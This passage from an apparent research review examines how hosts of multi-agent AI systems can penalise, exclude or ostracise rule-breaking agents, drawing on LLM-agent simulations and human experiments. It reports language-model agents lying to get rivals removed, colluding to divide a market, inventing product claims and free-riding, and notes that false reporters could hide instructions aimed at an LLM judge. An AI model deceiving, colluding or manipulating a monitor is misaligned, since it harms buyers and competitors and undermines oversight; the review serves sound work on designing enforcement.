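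The exact ranking is less certain than the table suggests. In a smaller test with four runs per setting, Ye and Steinhardt tried different values of *k* on chatbots told to win. The score was 3.13 with *k* = 3, 6.61 with *k* = 5 and 3.64 with *k* = 7. They attribute such jumps to chance. If chance can move a score by 3 points, it could also explain many of the gaps between mechanisms, even with twice as many runs. EscRepVote's main advantage is that it had no very bad result.

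The simulations also divide agents into good and bad, whereas many real agents would report honestly most of the time and distort the truth when a lot was at stake. The scoring treats any agent that broke a rule even once as a violator, so removing an agent for a single lapse counts as a success. A host therefore can't use the scores to judge whether removal was a proportionate penalty.

No new agents join during a run, and none return under another name. In an open system, a discredited reporter that returned under a new name would regain a reputation of 2/3, high enough for its reports alone to trigger checks. A host could adopt Alechina and colleagues' rule for newcomers and start reporters at zero, but it would then need another way for them to earn their first credit.

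Every mechanism except Naive uses a language model as judge. Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, so that checks would take little compute, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target it directly. The judge reads the reporter's reason, so a false reporter could hide instructions to the judge there. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes but use more compute per check, and the accused agent's competitors would still decide which cases it reviewed.

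### Several judges instead of one

A host could ask a group of members to judge an accusation. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, designed such a system for rules that need interpretation, such as Wikipedia's standards. A randomly selected committee votes on each contribution, because a single checker may call something a violation when it disagrees with the content, or not report a violation when it likes the content. Random selection also makes it harder for an agent to target a particular competitor, which agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could do freely.

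The committee cannot be certain of the right answer, so the system rewards or penalizes members according to whether they vote with the majority. A member that votes against the majority pays a token to the author. A member earns tokens when it votes for a violation and the majority does too. Because of the penalty, a member that votes without examining the case loses tokens on average, provided the others vote honestly. Without it, a member could call everything a violation and collect a reward whenever the majority agreed.

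But the system is also in equilibrium if every member always votes "acceptable" or every member always votes "unacceptable". Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the rules upheld. That is plausible for an encyclopedia but less so for a market full of competitors. Losing a token is also a minor loss if a false vote helps to remove a rival.

Committees also use a lot of resources. If each member's check uses resources worth a tenth of a post's value, a committee of ten uses up all of that value. Members also need to judge independently. If five judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9 percent of cases. If four of them copy the first, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the four extra judges add no accuracy.

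One remedy is to hide the votes until everyone has voted. The host can withhold them until a deadline. If members don't trust the host, each can submit a coded version of its vote that it can't change, then reveal the vote once all the codes are in. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated 100 agents that reviewed contributions to a shared knowledge base, five at a time. With hidden votes, 82.6 percent of the accepted contributions were good, compared with 74.4 percent without hiding. With more hostile or manipulative agents, the figures were 80.7 and 72.1 percent. Hiding votes helped more than weighting them by reputation, which added 3.2 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

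These agents were simple scripts, and a tenth of them were programmed to copy the reviewer with the highest reputation, so the size of the gain depends on how often agents are assumed to copy each other. Hiding votes also can't help when judges agree because they run on the same model and share its blind spots, a problem that Johnson leaves open. A host could reduce it by choosing judges built on different models. Withholding votes until a deadline takes very little effort, so a host that uses a committee should do it even if few members would copy.

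## Which penalties should come before exclusion, and do they work on AI agents?

Once a host has confirmed a violation, it has to choose a penalty. All five mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt tested used removal as the first penalty. Many human communities that share a resource start with something much milder and expel a member only after repeated offences.

### Why the first penalty can be small

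In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had managed a shared resource for a very long time, including Swiss and Japanese villages with common mountain land and irrigation groups in Spain and the Philippines. Their specific rules differed widely, but she found seven features that all of them had and an eighth in the larger and more complex ones. The table applies these "design principles" to the lake.

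| Design principle | What it would mean at the lake |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which companies may fish and which waters the rules cover |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The catch limit depends on how fast the fish in this lake breed |
| Collective choice | Most companies that have to obey the limit can help to change it |
| Monitoring | The inspectors are members or answer to the members |
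| Graduated sanctions | The penalty depends on how serious the offence was and on its context |
| Conflict resolution | Companies can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government does not challenge the companies' right to make rules |
| Nested layers, in large systems | Each bay has its own rules within those of the whole lake |

Ostrom found the first penalties in these communities surprisingly low. She explains this with "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term the political scientist Margaret Levi had used to describe taxpayers. People choose to comply as long as they believe most others do, but an authority can coerce those it catches cheating. On this account, even a small fine is useful because the offender learns from it that the group catches people, so the others are probably complying too.

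If a farmer took extra water because of an unusual problem, a large fine may cause resentment and make the farmer less willing to follow the rules later. The members who set the penalty may want leniency themselves one day. Repeat offenders are more dangerous because they undermine everyone's belief that others comply, so their penalties rise, eventually to banishment. By-laws in the Philippine irrigation groups usually allowed the group to suspend or expel a member and confiscate the member's land. Members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work a year and turned up for about 94 percent of them.

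Ostrom called her list speculative. She chose these communities because they had lasted, so they can't show how often groups with the same features failed. Zosh and colleagues' simulations of a shared resource only partly support graduated penalties. A central planner arrived at graduated fines when it could not redistribute the money, but at harsh ones when it could. When the agents voted for representatives who set the policy, they managed the resource fairly well without graduated fines.

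The principle may also not carry over to AI agents. Ostrom's farmers lived side by side for generations, knew each other's circumstances and expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, whereas an AI agent might join a marketplace for only ten minutes. An agent also can't learn from a small fine if it doesn't remember it the next time it acts.

### What a host can do short of exclusion

Whoever hosts AI agents can impose some penalties that a village cannot. Idowu and colleagues suggest disabling an agent's communication channels, cutting off its access to shared memory or revoking particular tools. For a shared knowledge base, Johnson proposes starting with warnings, then limiting how often an agent may contribute, then suspending it, and finally banning it.

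Johnson gives the ladder of penalties two purposes, deterrence and containment. Deterrence works only if the agent remembers its penalties or its operator pays attention to them. Containment limits damage even if nobody learns from the penalty, so it also works on a broken agent. Johnson would quarantine a broken agent for a limited time, then move it to the ordinary ladder if nobody has repaired it.

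*From Firms to Computation* (2025) shows how escalating penalties change incentives. It adds a penalty of λ*k* to the prisoner's dilemma, where *k* counts an agent's violations and λ sets how steeply the penalty rises. In the fishing version, an agent gains 2 by overfishing while its partner complies. If λ is 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for the first violation, 1.6 for the second and 2.4 for the third. An agent that considers only the current round would overfish twice, for net gains of 1.2 and 0.4, and then stop. A more far-sighted agent might stop sooner, because each violation raises the penalty for later ones.

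A penalty ladder that starts low therefore lets every agent profit from a few violations. If the host also lets old violations fade from the record, which the paper suggests as a way to forgive first-time mistakes, an agent can gain the 1.2 again each time its record clears. A host can accept this when a single violation does little damage.

### A market with a public ladder

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete ladder of penalties on language-model agents in a simulation of Cournot competition. Two firms, each run by a model, sell the same two products for many rounds. Each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of past prices, output and profits, and they keep notes.

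The firms in this market can harm buyers by dividing it between them. In the earlier study that the experiment replicates, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheap product is the other's expensive one. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of its expensive one, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheap product, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800, while buyers pay more and get less. Models in the earlier study settled into this arrangement without being told to collude.

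Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, the firms' instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might monitor them. In the third, an ordinary computer program enforced a public ladder of penalties using fixed thresholds.

| State | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
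| Active | None | |
| Warning | Public notice, no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Good conduct, or credits earned by it |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

The program looked for firms that changed output together, kept their output unusually similar, dominated a product or specialised heavily in one. A firm could earn a credit with two consecutive rounds of better conduct and spend it to lower its fine by one level. Each round, every firm received a notice with its own status, its competitor's status and advice on how to recover.

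Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairs of firms. In three pairs, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, each firm used a different one of these models. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much more concentrated and specialised production was than it would be under competition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Public ladder |
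|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ladder lowered the mean tier for all six pairs. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms.

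These results leave some doubt about how much buyers would benefit. The program penalised the same concentration and specialisation that the collusion tier measures, and the notices told firms to diversify. A firm could diversify and still keep its total output low and its prices high. Profits fell by 16 percent, but part of the drop comes from the fines. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the fines and the notices, because firms under the written prohibition received no feedback on their conduct.

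### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

Δ*π* is what a firm gains per round by colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss from that penalty. In the example above, Δ*π* is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. If *p* is 0.5 and *S* is 1,000, the expected penalty is 500, so collusion seems unprofitable.

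But the two sides of this condition cover different periods. The gain is per round, whereas *p* is the probability of a penalty within a monitoring window, which can last several rounds. If the window is five rounds long, each firm gains 5 × 356, or about 1,780, before it faces an expected penalty of 500, and collusion pays very well. For a window of *w* rounds, the condition should be

*pS* ≥ *w*Δ*π*,

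ignoring any discount for later losses. With *p* at 0.5 and a window of five rounds, *S* has to be at least 3,560, which is roughly what a firm loses if the host takes all its profit for two rounds.

A host can avoid the problem by counting everything per round. The next table shows how often the host would have to fine a colluding firm at each level to cancel the gain of 356.

| Fine | Amount taken from a profit of 1,800 | Share of colluding rounds the host must fine |
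|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 630 | 56 percent |
| 75 percent | 1,350 | 26 percent |
| 100 percent | 1,800 | 20 percent |

Because a warning carries no fine, two firms might collude until they are warned, compete until the warning expires, and then collude again. Each would gain about 1,780 from every five rounds of collusion without ever paying a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend testing penalty ladders for such cycles. A host could prevent this by keeping expired warnings on record, so that the next violation leads directly to a fine.

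### How often the market suspended a firm

Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds. Nearly all the penalties were therefore milder than exclusion, but every firm knew that suspension was possible. The experiment had no version without that threat, so it can't show how well warnings and fines would work alone.

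The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed nearly five fines per run on average. In most runs, then, the ladder corrected firms' conduct after they had started to divide the market, rather than simply scaring them into competing.

There was good reason to avoid suspensions in this market, because suspending one of two firms leaves a monopoly. With the costs above and the experiment's limit of 100 units per firm, the remaining firm could earn about 3,025 a round, more than twice its competitive profit and far more than it could earn by colluding. A 100 percent fine costs the offender as much as a suspension for that round, but its goods still reach the market. To use fines this way, the host has to hold the agent's payments or a deposit.

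### When exclusion weakens the group

Suspending a member can also harm the group when the group needs that member's work. *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, 2023) simulated 90 simple agents trying to climb out of a pit with 60 levels. An enemy guards each level, and the enemies become stronger as the group climbs. Each agent can fight, defend or "cower" (avoid the fight to recover strength). After each victory the group shares out weapons, shields and potions, but there are never enough for everyone.

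The group agrees on rules about who has to fight, and an elected leader can bar an agent that breaks them from the shared equipment for a number of levels. A barred agent fights less effectively, so the penalty also hurts everyone else. Suppose ten agents each do 12 points of damage with a weapon and 6 without, and the enemy can withstand 100. Together they do 120 points and win, but if the leader bars four of them, they do only 96. The enemy then survives to strike back, which leaves fewer healthy agents to fight the next, stronger enemy.

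Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways to set the length of a ban. With a fixed length, the group climbed highest when bans lasted four levels. With no bans, agents that rarely fought took equipment others would have used, and bans of seven levels or more left too many agents unarmed. The second method lengthened the ban for unusually healthy offenders and shortened it for unusually weak ones. This helped most when the initial ban was very short, but long initial bans still did harm.

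In the third method, an agent's ban grew by one level with each repeat offence, up to a maximum. Raising the maximum above five made no difference, because agents rarely reached it. An agent had to serve bans of 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels before it received a ban of 5, and between bans it could collect equipment and return to full strength.

Blackledge and colleagues conclude that growing bans are the best strategy, but all three methods did equally well at the best length of four. The advantage of growing bans is that a host doesn't need to know the best length in advance, since a real group can't go through its collapse again to find it.

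The experiment is better evidence for containment than for deterrence. Blackledge and colleagues explain their results mainly by who held the equipment, and only suggest that growing bans might also have encouraged agents to take part. Long fixed bans did much less damage if each new leader cancelled the previous leader's bans.

*Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (2017) models a population in which strategies that earn more spread. In the model, excluding free riders controls them better than fining them, even when the fine is increased, which seems to contradict the case for milder penalties. But groups there lose little by excluding a free rider, because it wasn't contributing to the shared good. Blackledge's offenders would have fought in some later battles, so excluding them would have meant losing those contributions. A host should therefore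 consider what an agent contributes between violations before suspending it.

### When members punish each other

Agents that have to punish each other from their own funds have done less well than those in the market, where a program decided whom to penalise. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three from that member.

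The agents would have needed few tokens to punish a free rider. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes nothing saves 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. The other six could take 18 tokens from it by spending one each. The table compares four of the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
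|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did but rarely punished anyone, so fear of punishment probably explains little of their cooperation. They may have contributed and joined the group with sanctions because they were already cooperative. The o3-mini agents also always joined that group but contributed only about half their tokens, so having penalties available was clearly not enough. The game also gave agents new names every round, so members couldn't recognise repeat offenders and increase their penalties.

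Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models trained to reason at length free-rode more than the others. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them were run only once, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

In another experiment, the option to punish slightly reduced cooperation among language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with people in a ten-round, four-player public goods game. The option to punish raised people's average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

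The models often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish high contributors too, perhaps because free riders are taking revenge for earlier punishment. However, among the agents, Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5.

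The experiment may not have tested deterrence fairly. Teo prints the instructions that agents received when they decided how much to contribute, and these describe the game but don't mention that punishment follows. If agents in the punishment condition received the same text, they had no warning that a low contribution could be punished. The software also counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

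Some AI agents punish readily. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that four language models punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did, and were less influenced by the cost of punishing. People punished more as a division became more unfair, while the models punished a 16:14 split almost as readily as a 20:10 split. DeepSeek-V3, one of the four, gave about 20 rewards for every punishment in Guzman Piedrahita's game, so how a model enforces a rule seems to depend heavily on the options it has. A host that lets members penalise each other should therefore fix the penalty for each offence in advance, or its agents may treat small and large violations alike.

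### Telling the agent why it lost

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining why penalties work on some agents and not others. In its simulated marketplace, 30 language-model merchants write product listings and can invent features to attract buyers. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints. When a merchant gets many complaints, the platform lowers its rating, and the merchant sells less.

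Losing sales barely changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated less only when a drop in rating also triggered a short note telling them to watch their reputation and sales, and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. A general note of the same length, sent at the same moments, had no effect. With both the penalty and the reputation note, the share of merchants' added claims that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

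How long the note lasted also mattered. If it disappeared once the rating recovered, merchants went back to inventing features, and fabrication repeatedly rose and fell. When the note stayed in the merchant's instructions after the first drop, fabrication settled at 20 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 16 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Explaining the link between fabrication, reputation and sales in advance worked less well. The merchants talked about correcting themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still invented.

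Yang and colleagues wanted merchants to be honest out of self-interest. They rejected a version of the note that spelled out the honesty rule because it made merchants honest even when lying had no consequences for them. A host would have no reason to object to this effect, but none of the general honesty instructions the researchers tried worked reliably, so a host shouldn't rely on such a note without also having a penalty.

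This helps to explain the other results. The firms in *Institutional AI* learned every round their status, what they had paid and how to recover. Seyedin and colleagues' managers raised cooperation in groups with a habitual free rider, and they could talk to the agents as well as punish them. Teo's agents apparently decided how much to contribute without any mention of punishment. The successful systems also targeted actual offenders more reliably, and the experiments used different games and models, so nobody has yet shown how much each difference matters.

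In an open system, a host can send such a notice but can't make an agent read or remember it, because the operator controls the agent's instructions and memory. The host could attach the notice to every later transaction until the agent's record is clean, and send a copy to the operator. If neither the agent nor the operator responds, the host has to rely on containment, such as limiting how many listings the agent may post.

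### Sparing honest agents

Even a mild penalty is unfair if it mostly hits agents that did nothing wrong. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace lost 9 percent of their sales under a strong flat penalty. Their own rule avoids this by ignoring complaints below a threshold:

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *τ* is the threshold, *r* is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set the severity. With *τ* at 7.5 percent, a merchant with 5 percent complaints loses nothing, while one with 12 percent pays for the 4.5 points above the threshold. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. A calculating merchant could invent just enough to stay below the threshold, but the models that the researchers told to do this invented far too much and lost their reputations.

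The rule is harshest on the most trusted merchants. With *λ* at 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. Ostrom's farmers, by contrast, went easy on a neighbour who normally kept the rules. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so each complaint stands for more deceived buyers. The farmers could usually find out why a neighbour had taken extra water. A host can be lenient with a good record if it can investigate individual cases, but probably not if it sees only complaint counts.

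Escalating penalties are little use against an agent that can destroy the shared resource in one step or that profits from the system's failure. A host can avoid expelling such an agent hastily by suspending its dangerous permissions immediately and deciding on the penalty after reviewing the evidence.

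## What happens when members refuse to deal with a rule-breaker?

When a system has no host to suspend a rule-breaker, the other members can still ostracize it. How well this protects them depends largely on how they are connected and how many of them join in.

### Blocking and gossip in a network

In *Distributed Norm Enforcement*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2008) simulated 100 simple agents over 1,000 rounds. The agents form a network, and an agent that wants a partner must find one through its neighbours, who can pass the request on to theirs. Partners then play the prisoner's dilemma, in which the norm is to cooperate. Violators always break the norm. Enforcers and passive members both cooperate, but enforcers shun known violators while passive members deal with anyone.

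Suppose a violator reaches an enforcer through two other agents and cheats the enforcer. The enforcer stops dealing with the violator and tells the two agents in between (*gossip*). If either of them is also an enforcer, it refuses to pass on the violator's requests (*blocking*). The violator then has to find partners by another route.

An enforcer can block a violator in one direction or both. With one-way blocking, it refuses requests from the violator but still lets requests through in the other direction, so an agent that hasn't heard the gossip may end up interacting with the violator. Two-way blocking stops requests in both directions, which protects more agents but can cut off honest members whose only connection to the rest of the network runs through the violator.

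The researchers compared three network shapes: trees, random networks and "small worlds", which have mostly local links and a few long shortcuts. Trees isolated violators best because they have only one path between any two agents, so a single enforcer on that path can cut the connection. The other networks usually have another route. When violators made up 20 percent of the population or more, they formed their own sub-society and kept dealing with each other. *Friends No More*, an earlier account of the mechanism by Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, also reports that complete ostracism isn't always possible, but that the mechanism substantially reduces the number of victims.

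Passive members suffered more violations as the number of enforcers grew, because violators blocked by the enforcers turned to passive members instead. Suppose ten violators each cheat one partner per round. If all 90 other agents are passive, each suffers a violation about once every nine rounds. If 50 of them become enforcers and block every violator, and the violators still find a partner each round, each of the 40 remaining passive members suffers a violation about once every four rounds.

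At these numbers, agents that followed the rule also began to do better on average than violators. With 10 percent violators, this required more than five enforcers for every four passive members, or more than 50 enforcers in a population of 100. A small group of enforcers would therefore mainly protect its own members.

The simulation makes permanent exclusion look better than it is because it assumes that agents never misidentify cheaters, agents never lie, and violators never reform. Every blocked agent in the simulation therefore deserves exclusion and would cheat again if readmitted, so permanent exclusion is always the right choice there.

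A small error rate would change this. An honest agent with a 0.1 percent chance of being falsely accused in each round has a 63 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once over 1,000 rounds. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, which models gossip with random errors, notes that others may mistake a cooperator for a cheat and exclude it. Deliberate lies would make this worse, and the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments told many when they could gain from a competitor's removal.

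### Why members would carry out the threat

The enforcers in the simulation shun violators because they are programmed to. A self-interested member might prefer to forgive, since the group may need the offender's work. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, illustrate the problem with a tribe that threatens to expel anyone who skips the hunt. A man called Uurguu skips it, then points out that everyone will have more meat if he stays and hunts tomorrow. The others expel him anyway, and the paper explains why this can be rational.

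In the model, each round has two stages. First, any member can expel any other for that round with a single vote, and there is no penalty for voting. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. A larger group produces more per member when its members cooperate, but its size makes no difference if nobody does.

The argument starts from the last round, when nobody cooperates because no punishment can follow. The group therefore loses nothing by expelling someone in that round, so the threat to do so is credible and makes members cooperate in the round before.

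In earlier rounds, the whole group loses an offender's work when it expels them. Members still vote for expulsion because the others will expel anyone who doesn't, and a member who spared the offender would bear that penalty alone. As a result, everyone cooperates until the last round.

Exclusion deters shirking only if a member loses more from a round of exclusion than from cooperating. If cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 2 and exclusion lowers it by 3, a member that shirks saves at most 2 now and loses at least 3 in the next round. Members also have to care nearly as much about the next round as about this one. An expelled member returns after one round with no further penalty, so exclusion doesn't need to be permanent to work.

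The threat of expulsion is weakest in the last round, when members are indifferent about expelling an offender. If voting were even slightly inconvenient, nobody would do it, and the threat would then fail in each earlier round, back to the first. The model also has a second equilibrium in which nobody cooperates and nobody expels. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that "a little morality", a slight satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, makes cooperation the only equilibrium and can outweigh a small inconvenience from voting.

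Ostracism can uphold a bad rule by the same logic. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players choose twice between a custom and a better alternative. Each earns 25 in a round where all follow the custom and 100 in a round where all choose the alternative. A player who abandons the custom alone earns 40 and then loses 150 when the others expel it. Everyone therefore follows the custom in the first round and switches to the alternative in the second, earning 125 in total instead of a possible 200. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also mention a custom of refusing to hire Black workers, which employers might follow for fear that others would stop trading with them.

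As they point out, their model doesn't fit sellers in the same market. Sellers usually gain when a competitor disappears, so they need no persuading to expel a rule-breaker. The difficulty is stopping them from expelling competitors that have done nothing wrong.

### When exclusion is cheaper than a fine

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen think a group that can impose large enough fines has little need for ostracism, because a fine benefits the rest of the group while an expulsion deprives it of a member. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff, and no one receives the fine.

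The model is a public goods game in which contributing costs 1 and the pot triples before the group of five divides it. A punisher contributes and pays 0.03 to fine each free rider 0.5. An excluder contributes and pays 0.03 to shut each free rider out of the division. The table shows what happens when one contributor is grouped with four free riders.

| What the contributor does | Contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
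|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fines all four | −0.52 | 0.10 |
| Excludes all four | 1.88 | 0 |

A contributor that fines the free riders ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. One that excludes them keeps the whole pot of 3, less its contribution and the 0.12 it spent. In the model, players copy strategies that earn more, so excluders can spread through a population that starts out with almost nothing but free riders, and punishers cannot. Sasaki and Uchida show that this requires the cost of each exclusion to be below

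(*r* − 1)*c*/(*n* − 1),

where *r* is the multiplier, *c* the contribution and *n* the size of the group. Here the limit is 0.5. In a group of ten it would be about 0.22, because a lone excluder has more free riders to deal with.

Exclusion also works better than punishment when some members contribute but leave the enforcement to others. These members always earn more than punishers, so punishers gradually disappear and free riders then take over. They also earn more than excluders in the same group. But when excluders are rare, these members often end up in groups where nobody excludes, and have to share the pot with free riders. As long as a few free riders keep turning up, the two kinds of contributor can coexist. With the numbers above, the formulas give a balance of about 63 percent excluders, though about 4.5 percent would be enough to make free riding unprofitable.

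That is far fewer than the majority of enforcers the network simulation needed. A single excluder in a group of five denies a free rider the entire pot, while an enforcer in a network closes only its own links. Ostracism by scattered members is therefore much weaker than exclusion from a common pool, which any one member can enforce alone.

*The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) found a similar advantage in refusing entry. Cooperation failed when anyone could join a group, but lasted when a candidate needed every member's approval. In a market, the same rule would let any one seller keep out a new competitor.

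Sasaki and Uchida's result depends on excluders recognising free riders at almost no cost. If monitoring were costly, members who skipped it would do better even with no free riders present, and cooperation would no longer be stable. When attempts to exclude succeeded only half the time, a population of excluders persisted at a cost of 0.18 per attempt but collapsed at 0.28. An excluder that can remove only one free rider per group also takes a net loss among free riders, so the strategy can't become established.

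Whether excluding a member helps or hurts the others depends mainly on how the group shares what it produces. Suppose four agents each put 10 into a pot, a fifth puts in 6, and the pot grows by 60 percent before they divide it equally. Each agent receives 14.72, but the first four would receive 16 each if they excluded the fifth. As long as the multiplier stays the same, removing any member that contributes less than the average leaves more for each of the others.

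But many goods don't shrink when more members use them. If each unit contributed is worth 0.2 to every member regardless of group size, each remaining member loses 1.2 a round when an agent that contributes 6 is removed. A fine would keep that contribution and might increase it. Fish and customers, like the pot, have to be divided among members, while shared software or a knowledge base is closer to a good that everyone can use in full. Members of a joint project therefore lose more by shunning a mediocre contributor than sellers lose by shunning a bad competitor, and should be slower to do it.

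### People who could expel each other

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested expulsion in a game of the second kind. The 128 students played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each period, a student received 10 experimental dollars and could contribute any part of them, and every dollar contributed paid 20 cents to each member of the group. Each student earned $32 a period if everyone contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed.

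Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 percent of the money in the first period to 8 percent in the last. In the version with expulsion, students saw what each member had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the members voted against a person, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game, received only $5 a period and could no longer vote. Each student who had voted for the expulsion paid 25 cents.

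Once expulsion was allowed, students who had already played without it started by contributing 83 percent and reached almost 98 percent by the twelfth period. New students started at 87 percent. When they played a second time, they started at about 95 percent and reached 100. Average earnings were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it, even counting the expelled students.

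Groups rarely had to use their power to expel. They expelled 4.5 of their 16 members on average in the first setting, 2.25 in the second and 1.25 when the same students played again. Every expelled student was either the lowest contributor or the second lowest, expelled along with the lowest. Students could also see votes that fell short of half. These votes served as warnings at no cost to anyone, and students who received them usually contributed more in the next period.

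Expelling a student cost the remaining members more than the 25-cent fee. Most expelled students had just contributed something, and the average contribution was a little over $6. Had those contributions continued, each remaining member would have earned $1.20 a period from them, or about $17 over the remaining 14 periods if the expulsion came right after the first. Groups still gained overall because the threat of expulsion raised everyone else's contributions by more than the loss.

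Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that members who cared only about their own earnings, and knew the others did too, would never vote to expel anyone. The students' votes therefore suggest that some of them wanted to punish free riders for its own sake, a motive much like Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's "little morality". However, contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when members no longer faced a vote.

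Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied a shorter exclusion, with gossip instead of a public record. Their 216 participants each played three games of six rounds, in groups of four that changed every round so that nobody met the same partner twice in a game. Each participant received 10 points a round, and the group's contributions were doubled and split equally among its members.

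| Game | Average total contribution, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 |
| With notes to a past partner's next group | 29.8 |
| With notes and a vote to exclude | 42.9 |

In the third game, two votes were enough to exclude a person for one round, during which they earned nothing. The average counts these rounds, 15 percent of the total, as contributions of zero. Contributions still fell from round to round when people could only gossip, but rose when they could also exclude each other. Groups never excluded their highest contributor.

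People who had sat out a round contributed 2.86 points more when they returned than they had before, while everyone else's contributions rose by 0.26 over the same period. Some of this difference may be because the excluded people had contributed little and so had more room to increase. Still, participants who gave less than half their points in the first round raised their average contribution from 2.7 in that round to 7.8 in the sixth. This is fairly good evidence that many offenders reform after a short exclusion, whereas the violators in the network simulation could never reform.

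Excluding people also took time to raise earnings. When a group shrank to three, the researchers lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, so the remaining members lost the benefit of whatever the fourth would have contributed. Earnings per person in the game with exclusion were the highest of the three games only from the fifth round, and total group earnings only in the sixth. A group that breaks up after three rounds could easily earn less if it excludes anyone.

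Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with fines in a four-round game. The option to gossip raised both cooperation and earnings. The option to fine others, which cost one point for every three taken, had no overall effect on cooperation and lowered earnings. Cooperation did improve in the last two rounds, so fines might have worked better in a longer game.

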